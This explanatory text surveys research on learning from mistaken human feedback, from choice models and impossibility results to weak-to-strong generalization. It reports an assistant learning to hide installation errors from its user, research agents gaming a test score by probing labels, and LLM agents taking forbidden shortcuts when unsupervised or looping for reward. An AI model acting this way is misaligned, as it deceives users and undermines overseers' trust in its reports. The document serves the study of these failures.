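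*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether human teachers create such cycles. Thirty-nine people were asked to teach virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of a garden. Each person saw single steps by 24 dogs and responded on a scale from −1, a mild electric shock, to +1, a few treats. On average, a dog that walked part of the path and returned through the garden would have earned a net +1.20 per lap. Only one participant gave feedback suited to a reward maximiser. About nine in ten thought a dog would accept two scoldings in exchange for four lots of praise, so they had no reason to think punishment in the garden would prevent the loop.

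Teachers might correct the problem once they saw a dog going in circles. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 180 people trained simulated dogs that learned from their feedback over ten simulated days. Some dogs maximised reward. Others used Bayes' rule to infer which policy the teacher wanted, treating a reward as a sign that the last action was correct.

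People taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that inferred the teacher's policy consistently learned to enter the house. The reward maximisers stayed outside and collected more praise. Their teachers didn't reduce the rewards for intermediate steps any more than the policy-inferring dogs' teachers did. Reward maximisers that used a map to plan ahead were harder to teach than those without one, and they received slightly larger rewards for those steps. In simulations, a teacher who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished wrong turns could train every type of dog, so the reward maximisers were capable of learning the task.

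Punishment can work as a message too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to be as effective as a harmful one.

The dog experiments are good evidence that people don't naturally teach in a way that suits reward maximisers, but weaker evidence that any one alternative is right. In the 2015 experiment, 17 of the 39 teachers followed the pattern the researchers expected, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 17 judged the type of square the dog had walked onto, so they rewarded the dog for staying on the path even when it was walking away from the house. A learner that took every reward to mean "that was the correct step" would also misunderstand this second group.

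## Modelling how a teacher's ratings go wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that a designer is exponentially more likely to pick a proxy the better it works. Most methods that learn from people make the same assumption about each choice or rating:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses the name "logit choice model" for what other researchers call Boltzmann rationality. In this model, a person comparing two options chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the options' values.

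β measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose that in the board game the winning move is worth 1 and the alternative 0. A teacher with β = 0 picks the winning move half the time, one with β = 2.2 picks it 90 percent of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it more than 99 percent of the time. If the winning move is better by only 0.1, the teacher with β = 2.2 picks it just 55 percent of the time. The model therefore predicts more slips between nearly equal options, which is more realistic than a fixed slip rate.

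The learner uses the formula in reverse, inferring rewards from the teacher's choices. If a teacher prefers A to B 90 percent of the time, A must be worth 2.2/β more than B. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that unlimited comparisons reveal the total reward of every possible course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. So if people choose according to the formula, an agent can learn from their choices how to behave.

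However, for any positive β, the formula gives the better option a probability above one half, so it cannot describe a teacher who usually prefers the worse option. When the chess teacher approves the capture in 90 percent of sacrifice positions, the learner has to conclude that captures are better there, and β only affects how much better.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

To allow for bias, a learner could try to infer how the teacher chooses as well as what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's goal into behaviour, including all her biases. They show that even knowing what she would do in every situation doesn't reveal her goal, because many combinations of goal and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

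Take a teacher who always approves whichever move gains more pieces. Each of these explanations fits every rating she will ever give:

| Her goal | Her planner |
|---|---|
| To see the learner win | Judges by counting pieces, so she misjudges sacrifices |
| To give exactly the ratings she gives | Perfectly rational |
| To avoid giving exactly those ratings | Perfectly anti-rational, always picking the worst option |
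| None | Follows a fixed rule, whatever her goal |
| To see the learner lose | Reverses her goal, then judges by counting pieces |

For any goal, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the No Free Lunch theorem then applies, so every policy risks at least half the maximum possible regret.

Most of these explanations are absurd, and the usual way to exclude absurd hypotheses is Occam's razor, the preference for simple ones. A standard formal version measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference favours the wrong explanations:

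1. A goal and planner that fit the behaviour also determine it, since running the planner on the goal reproduces it. So their description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone.
2. The explanations in the middle three rows need only a few extra lines of code on top of that description. For the perfectly rational teacher, these lines give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and tell her to pick the highest reward.
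3. A sensible explanation needs more, because it has to specify where and by how much her choices depart from her goal.
4. Reversing both the goal and the planner of a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

In the board game, "she approves whatever gains pieces" already predicts all the ratings. Adding "but she wants the learner to win" makes the description longer without improving any prediction. If the addition takes 20 bits, and each bit halves the prior probability, the shorter description starts out about a million times as probable.

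The third step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, having people recall the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include such details. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation has the shortest code, but they would need to know the correct explanation first.

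Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If the measure also counts running time, the explanation that gives the teacher no goal still scores well, because computing her behaviour takes no longer than running her fixed rule. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because an absurd explanation can meet this requirement by using one row of the table in some situations and a different row in others.

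### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would let a learner infer the rest from data.

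One way to infer someone's goal is to look at how they reached their choice. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but the calculations use different information. An observer who could read Alice's reasoning could tell the goals apart, provided the observer knew what each step referred to.

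A more common approach is to assume that people are roughly rational. This excludes the anti-rational teacher, but it favours the perfectly rational one, whose goal is to give exactly the ratings she gives. A learner that makes only this assumption will treat every bias as part of the goal, so it will conclude that the chess teacher wants captures. The learner also needs an assumption about goals, such as that a person has the same goal in many different positions.

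*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether assumptions like these are enough. It describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random slips can't tell whether he underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. A learner that explains his behaviour by a preference for short-term rewards might infer that he enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that he can write it again.

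Their method trains a neural network to act as the person's planner, then searches for the reward that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. It assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version also assumes the planner is close to optimal, so it starts from a network trained on optimal behaviour. Another assumes instead that the observer already knows the person's goal in some tasks.

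The tests used simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Some of these people planned optimally, while others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by immediate rewards. With and without random noise, there were twelve types in all. The score is the share of the maximum reward that an agent would earn by planning with the inferred goal, averaged over the twelve types:

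| What the learner assumed about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67.0% |
| Optimal apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| Unknown planner, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown planner, goal known in 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. When the network learned the goal and planner together with no starting assumption, the goals it inferred were almost worthless. A fairly weak assumption raised the score to 86.4 percent.

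The neural network plans only approximately, which lowered its scores. For people who really were optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1 percent, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their full results look more mixed across all twelve types of people. The exact planner scored above 96 percent for four of the five biased types without noise, although it did not account for their biases. But it scored below 50 percent for four of the six noisy types, so its overall average was only 71.9 percent.

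No real people took part, and Shah and colleagues admit it is a very strong assumption that biases stay the same across tasks. In the board game, the learner could show the teacher positions where it knows for certain which move wins, such as a checkmate in two moves. If she approved a capture instead, it would learn that she counts pieces. But she might see short checkmates correctly and count pieces only when a sacrifice takes ten moves to pay off. After testing her only on short checkmates, the learner would wrongly conclude that she was reliable.

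A teacher's bias can help a learner that has modelled it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from the choice which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer which reward is larger from the direction the person moves.

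### Scoring a move for where it leads

A designer can model particular errors that people are known to make, instead of learning biases from scratch. One such error is to report means as if they were ends. As Van Roy notes, a chess player cares about protecting the queen only as far as it helps to win. But someone who compares two short clips of play will naturally prefer the one that ends with the queen safe.

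The standard method for learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people judge each clip only by the total reward inside it, and applies the exponential choice model to those totals. Van Roy illustrates the problem with this assumption using a robot on a grid that has to reach treasure in one corner. Clips that stop short of the treasure all contain zero reward, so the model predicts that people will be indifferent between them. Real people would prefer the clips in which the robot moves towards the treasure, and the method can account for that preference only by assigning a reward for getting closer.

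*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* considers people who judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the long-run value of the state where it ends. If they compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states together, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant. Unlimited data doesn't correct the error, because the method uses the wrong model of what people are reporting. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and long-run value.

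Even a small share of value in that mixture can do great harm. In the earlier three-state example, the best policy crosses a −1 state to collect a prize of 100, then waits, and averages 8.25 per step over rounds of 12 steps. The long-run value of a state measures how much more than this average the agent will earn before it is back in the waiting state:

- The waiting state has a value of 0.
- The −1 state has a value of 99 − 2 × 8.25 = 82.5.
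- The prize state has a value of 100 − 8.25 = 91.75.

Now suppose the learned reward is 85 percent true reward and 15 percent value. In the −1 state, it is 0.85 × (−1) + 0.15 × 82.5, or about 11.5. In the prize state, it is about 98.8. An agent that keeps collecting the prize averages (11.5 + 98.8)/12, or 9.2 per step, so it earns more learned reward by staying in the −1 state and receiving 11.5 every step. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average.

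The agent makes this mistake whenever value accounts for more than about 12 percent of the learned reward. If the prize is 1,000 and a round takes 102 steps, the threshold falls to just over 1 percent. The paper proves that for any fixed share, however small, a large enough prize and a long enough wait lead to the worst outcome.

This happens because the environment doesn't let the agent return often to the state with the high reward, but does let it stay as long as it likes in a state that is promising but unrewarding. Chess is roughly like this, because checkmate ends the game, but a player who is far ahead can delay it for many moves. The same is true of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a reward learned from people's judgments climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed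 there.

The paper also gives a hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward favours short successes, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example. According to the paper, a learned reward is unlikely in practice to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

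Some ways of rating moves avoid the problem in theory. If teachers score each move by how much worse it is than the best available move, maximising those scores still leads to the best policy. However, the paper cites experiments in which agents did poorly when the learned scores only approximated such scores.

Van Roy describes a more direct remedy, which changes the choice model. The new model scores a clip by the sum of its rewards plus the value of its final state, and the learner estimates rewards and values as separate quantities from the same choices. This would help with a teacher who approves captures because she expects them to lead to wins. Her expectations are wrong in sacrifice positions, so the learner would have to estimate the values she assigns to states, not the true ones. Comparisons of finished games would be especially useful for this, since no moves remain for her to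 anticipate.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also have the right goal and still give a bad rating because she doesn't know what the agent did. Lang and colleagues extend the exponential model to cover this. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from her observations, then chooses according to the value she expects given that belief. A standard learner treats her ratings as ratings of what actually happened, so it learns to do whatever looks best to her.

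The paper's main example is an AI assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. If a package doesn't appear in the log, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose making no attempt is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6, which is worse because the user doesn't find out about it. If she thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean no attempt or a hidden failure, she rates it −3. This is higher than her −5 for a visible failure, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. Her ratings stop rewarding this only if she believes that more than five in six silent logs conceal a failure.

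Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Raters think the policy is better than the truly best policy, and they overestimate it by more than they do the best one. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend deception.

A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can produce a long log that proves it worked. The user would rather not read the log, but if she tends to assume that silence means the assistant skipped the job, training teaches it to produce the log anyway. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a policy gives up true reward to stop raters underestimating it. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best to raters differs from the one that is best, then the policy that looks best must show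 deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

A learner that knew exactly what the rater believed would sometimes avoid these problems, but her ratings can still leave the goal ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of their values from her rating. An average of 5 fits values of 6 with messages on and 4 with them off, but it also fits 0 with messages on and 10 with them off, in which case the assistant should always switch them off. In the example with the long log, however, the ratings determine the goal completely.

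Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated user in four versions of the two tasks. Standard training chose the wrong action in all four, while training that accounted for the user's beliefs chose the best action in three. They attribute one of these three successes to luck, because their theory predicts that the goal was still ambiguous in that version. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors.

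The learner in these tests received the user's exact beliefs, which no real learner would. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause small errors in the inferred goal, but only if the ratings would determine the goal when the beliefs are known exactly. They also acknowledge that people don't form a probability for every sequence of events in a complicated environment.

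Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of a few features. They describe an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if it was grasping it. A learner with a model of the viewers' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping, and would not reward the hand for blocking the view.

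In this model, the value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. She rates the outcome using the same weights, but applies them to the features she believes are present. The model therefore also covers people who see everything but misjudge it, such as a reader who can't tell whether a long proof is correct.

The chess teacher sees the whole board but believes that every capture brings the learner closer to winning. Suppose she thinks a capture makes one unit of progress towards winning and gains one unit of pieces, and she rates it 10. The learner knows only that the weights on progress and pieces add up to 10. If she also gives a 10 to a checkmate that makes one unit of progress and gains no pieces, the weight on progress must be 10 and the weight on pieces 0. The learner can now work out for itself how much progress a sacrifice makes,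 and value it correctly.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the features that people believe they see are varied enough, as in this example, to determine the value of everything that can happen. The learner needs to know those beliefs, but nobody has a list of the features people use. Lang and Forré show that a different set of features also works if it can represent every goal and every pattern of feedback that the true set allows, and if the resulting model is complete. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models, which may translate into human concepts. The work is theoretical, so we don't yet know whether the approach would work with real raters.

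### Learning how to interpret feedback

All these methods rely on someone to specify how feedback can go wrong, and that person may be mistaken. Abram Demski has proposed that an agent should also learn how feedback can go wrong, an approach he calls "learning normativity". He bases it on how children learn a language. They pick up correct usage from adults who make mistakes and can't state all the rules.

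*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* sets out what such an agent would need. The agent would treat no feedback as certain, and people could say how sure they were of the feedback they gave. It could also revise its interpretation of earlier feedback, which Demski considers necessary because people have systematic biases. The learner in the board game made this kind of revision when it saw the teacher approve games won with fewer pieces and began to discount her ratings of captures. But it could do so only because its designer had included "misjudges sacrifices" among its hypotheses.

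Demski wants the list itself to be open to correction, along with the rule for correcting it, the rule for correcting that rule, and so on without end. People can comment on only a few of these levels, so what the agent learns at one level has to carry over to others. For example, an agent that learned not to trust a teacher's piece count might also become more careful about other rules of thumb, including its own.

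People would also need to be able to criticise the agent's reasoning directly, even when they can't point to a bad result. Ordinary Bayesian updating handles this poorly, because if a person rejects one bad hypothesis, very similar ones keep their probability, and someone would have to find and remove each of them. Demski would like the agent to generalise from the first correction. This would require hypotheses about the quality of other hypotheses, and even of themselves, and he says it is unclear how an agent should update them all. He has sketched an algorithm, but he says it doesn't properly allow the agent to reinterpret feedback.

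Rohin Shah, lead author of the work on learned biases, doubts that an agent needs to learn at every level. He thinks a method of interpreting feedback may only have to be good enough to produce good outcomes, especially once the agent has a reasonable idea of what being helpful means. He also questions whether people could give useful feedback at the higher levels, since in abstract discussions they often miss points that are obvious in a concrete case. He suspects that the exponential choice model has worked well simply because it treats feedback as uncertain.

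That kind of uncertainty keeps a learner from overreacting to slips, but when the error is systematic, it only delays the wrong conclusion. Suppose the chess learner allows for a 40 percent slip rate but has no hypothesis in which the teacher wants wins and misjudges sacrifices. After ten approvals of captures, the learner's odds that she wants captures are 58 to 1, and after fifty they are about 640 million to 1.

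## Experiments on learners trained by mistaken teachers

In experiments, trained networks sometimes end up closer to the true goal than their teacher, even though training adjusts them to match what the teacher provides, mistakes included, and most of them have no list of ways in which the teacher might be wrong. The outcome depends mainly on whether the teacher's mistakes are scattered or follow a pattern that the network can learn.

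### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on records of human games from the chess website Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. (A higher rating means a stronger player.) The networks learned to predict the next character of a game record. They were never given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the networks, the researchers had each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

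The first two networks reached a rating of about 1500, well above every player they had learned from, but the third did no better than the players it learned from.

The improvement comes from how the network picks its moves. It learns how often players choose each move in a position, and a setting called temperature controls how it uses those frequencies. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move about as often as the players did. Near zero, it almost always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted. Suppose half the players find the best move in some position, and the other half split evenly among five different blunders. The network would play the best move about half the time at a temperature of 1 and almost every time near zero.

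Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a network that reproduces the average of its teachers' choices can't outperform the best teacher. A network that picks the teachers' most common choice can do so when a single teacher plays perfectly apart from random slips, or when several teachers each play perfectly in different kinds of position and at random elsewhere.

Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote, so it makes play worse when most players make the same mistake. Suppose 70 percent of players capture a piece and 30 percent find the winning sacrifice. A network trained on their games plays the sacrifice about 30 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, but almost never at a temperature near zero.

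This may be why the third network failed. The researchers measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety in the games of players rated up to 1500 than in the other two sets. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. The explanation is plausible but unproven, partly because their measure leaves out most middlegame positions, which are nearly all unique.

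Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions. It raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some. Zhang and colleagues caution that lowering the temperature only removes errors, and is not evidence that a network can find ideas beyond any human expert. The network also didn't need to work out that the goal was to win, because it imitated moves and the most common move was often a good one.

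### Strong students and weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a case in which the student is more capable than its teacher. They were interested in whether people could supervise AI systems that outperform them, and used a small model in place of the people. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers, then have it label new examples.
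2. Train a large model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

In one of the smaller experiments, the teacher was an old image classifier that labelled photographs with 56.6 percent accuracy. The student, a stronger vision model, reached 64.2 percent after training on those labels and 74.9 percent after training on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between its teacher's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 42 percent. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of zero.

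The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. With ordinary training on the teacher's labels, the results differed a great deal between tasks:

| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles, finding the best first move | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and up to more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
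| Reward modelling, predicting which response people preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less of it on the chess puzzles. A reward model trained by a weak teacher ended up only slightly better than the teacher. This result is the most discouraging for agents that learn from rewards, because developers use reward models to produce the observed reward.

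Burns and colleagues improved the results on each task with a different technique, and no technique worked on every task. On the language benchmarks, they added a term to the training objective that favours confident answers, even when these contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. On chess puzzles, they improved results by training a chain of models of increasing size, each one labelling examples for the next. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the text of the conversations without the preference labels, which raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

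They think students can surpass their teachers because a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training text, so the labels only have to indicate which task it should do. The results may therefore be too optimistic, since that text contains many correct answers written by people, and knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student had never seen labelled images before.

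### Equal error rates, different results

In another set of experiments, Burns and colleagues kept the teacher's accuracy fixed and changed which answers were wrong. They trained simple classifiers on a medium-sized model's internal representation of science questions. The teacher could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all the teacher's mistakes. It ended up hardly more accurate than its teacher.

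They then replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the teacher's accuracy. The student was now much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher whose mistakes the student could reproduce. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy came close to the teacher's accuracy without the flips. Similarly, a network trained by a chess teacher who counts pieces and sometimes presses the wrong button would probably average out the wrong presses but still learn to count pieces.

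To make copying as easy as possible, the researchers added to each question a sentence stating the teacher's answer. The average PGR fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent, or from about 80 percent to 4.6 percent with the added confidence term.

Ordinary weak teachers fall between these extremes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes, sometimes before it had seen every example once. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding the peak required checking against correct answers.

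The largest students copied the fewest mistakes, which is encouraging but may not carry over to human teachers. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to predict, whereas a model trained on human writing has been trained extensively to predict what people write.

Later theoretical work supports some of these findings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's error. It concludes that the teacher must be accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that the student shouldn't train on the teacher's labels for too long. For tasks with numerical outputs, it proves that under certain assumptions a student can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The assumptions are needed because a student can also disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes.

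### Automated research on weak teachers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a project at Anthropic that used AI agents to look for better training methods. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion, and both predicted which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23 percent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing results. They reached 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000.

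One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78 percent, gives the student's training an explicit error model:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which response is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Estimate how often the weak teacher is wrong on comparisons of each kind, using features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees.
3. Combine the strong model's opinion with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, and train the student on the resulting probabilities.
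4. Repeat the last two steps twice, using the student's new predictions.

Suppose the teacher prefers response A, while the strong model initially gives A a 20 percent chance of being better. The probability that A is better rises to 83 percent if the teacher is wrong on 5 percent of such comparisons, but only to 27 percent if the teacher is wrong on 40 percent of them. The method resembles Dawid and Skene's, with the strong model as a second rater and an error rate that varies from one comparison to the next.

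However, this method works only if the second rater has some relevant knowledge. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the score rose by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They found that the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences might have helped. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the method tested on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, but the full write-up lists another with a PGR of 93 percent.

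The 97 percent figure also needs some caution because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made the test score an observed reward they could exploit. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Some worked out the correct label for a test example by changing only that prediction and checking whether the score went up. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but repeated testing can still favour methods that happen to suit the test data.

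Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers took two methods the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to maths and coding, adjusting only their numerical settings. The better method had a PGR of 94 percent on maths and 47 percent on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other reached 75 percent on maths but made coding performance worse. So the agents' methods can work beyond the original data, but not reliably.

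### Language models in games with a faulty reward

The student in the weak-to-strong experiments learns from fixed labels, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can seek out situations where its reward is wrong. Several of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid games that Jan Leike and colleagues released in 2017, test for this by scoring observed and true reward separately. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these games into text so language models could play them. They call the true reward "hidden" because the agent never receives it.

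Four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model were trained on the observed reward using the GRPO algorithm. In one game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden area. Taking the shortcut always lowers the true reward, but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present.

| Parameters | Observed reward before | True reward before | Observed reward after | True reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
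| 1.5 billion | −50 | −50 | Far above the true reward | Near 0 |
| 3 billion | −47 | −53 | Far above the true reward | Near 0 |
| 7 billion | −50 | −56 | About 25 in two of three runs | About 10 in two of three runs |
| 14 billion | −62.5 | −62.5 | About 40 (training unfinished) | About 25 (training unfinished) |

In Çağatan and Zhao's experiments, training greatly improved the true reward at every model size, because the untrained models could barely play the game. The models learned to reach the goal by the shortcut, which raised both the observed and the true reward. Çağatan and Zhao emphasise the gap that training opened between the two, but their statement that optimising the observed reward fails to improve the true reward does not match these results. The largest model earned the most true reward, but its gap of about 15 points was no smaller than that of the successful 7-billion-parameter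 runs.

The other game, Boat Race, is similar to CoastRunners but simpler. The agent gets observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. Before training, all four models had negative observed and true rewards. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had an observed reward of about 22 and a true reward of about 0, because they moved back and forth over a single arrow. The smaller models learned to do the same.

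Çağatan and Zhao blame the reward hacking on a lack of exploration, since the models found the loop immediately and never tried a lap. They tested several remedies across their games, including credit for individual steps, a prompt that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and more randomness in the model's outputs. None stopped the reward hacking. With the exploration prompt, the models took longer to settle on the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but still eventually used it.

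In Boat Race, exploration alone might not have been enough. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game, for a true reward of 48 and an observed reward of 24. The loop earned an observed reward of 22, so an agent that had tried both would have had very little reason to prefer laps based on observed reward.

Information from outside the reward helped. Telling another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its objective was to complete laps raised its average true reward from −9 to 22. It still scored far below the Thinking model, which had inferred what to do from the layout of the grid.

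A model can earn a high true reward without understanding the goal. Another game tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may shut it down; the designers want it to accept the interruption. The Thinking model did very well, with a true reward of 41, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

### A correct reward that fits two goals

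An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that contains no errors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this with CoinRun, a video game where the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

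When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so training on more levels of the same kind could not have taught the agent the difference.

The agent did much better when the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, and better still when they did so in more levels. At 2 percent, running to the end would still have earned the reward in at least 98 percent of levels, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the network learned.

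The extra levels helped because their reward was correct. In the board game, adding sacrifice positions to training would help only if someone who understands sacrifices rated them.

A Bayesian learner that considered only the two CoinRun goals would need one level with the coin somewhere else to tell which was right. Trained networks can need far more evidence. In a maze where the cheese always lay in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

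In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference must have come from the network and the training method, which act like a prior here.

A final game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Human teachers can cause this kind of error by rewarding a means as if it were the end, but this agent learned to pursue keys even though it was never rewarded for collecting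 them.

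## Whether a learner adopts the goal or the rating process

In CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and running to the right-hand end always earned the same reward. A teacher who makes systematic errors creates a different problem. Doing what she wants usually earns a high rating, but in the cases she misjudges, a learner has to do something else to get one. A more capable learner is more likely to notice the difference, so some AI safety researchers argue that better learning makes the problem worse.

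### The best predictor of the ratings

Suppose a network learns to predict the chess teacher's ratings in 1,000 positions. She approves the winning move in 950 of them, but in the other 50 the winning move is a sacrifice and she approves a capture instead. A network that expects her to approve whatever wins predicts 950 ratings correctly, while one that has also learned how she misjudges sacrifices predicts all 1,000. A small network might be unable to represent her mistake and treat those 50 ratings as noise, but a larger one can learn the pattern, and training will push it to do so.

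Yudkowsky makes this argument in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He says human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". An accurate model of the ratings has to include these errors, so it will predict high scores where people mistakenly give them. A more intelligent learner can't remove the errors, because they come from the raters. Yudkowsky writes that if an AI learned the ratings perfectly and maximised them, the raters would die.

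Abram Demski has made a similar point about agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it. The model that best fits the data traces the reward to the reward button, or whatever physical device produces it. The designers would prefer a model that traces the reward to human values, even if it predicts the reward slightly less accurately. Manipulation raises the same difficulty. An agent can predict feedback very well by assuming that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates, and on that assumption no feedback could be corrupted.

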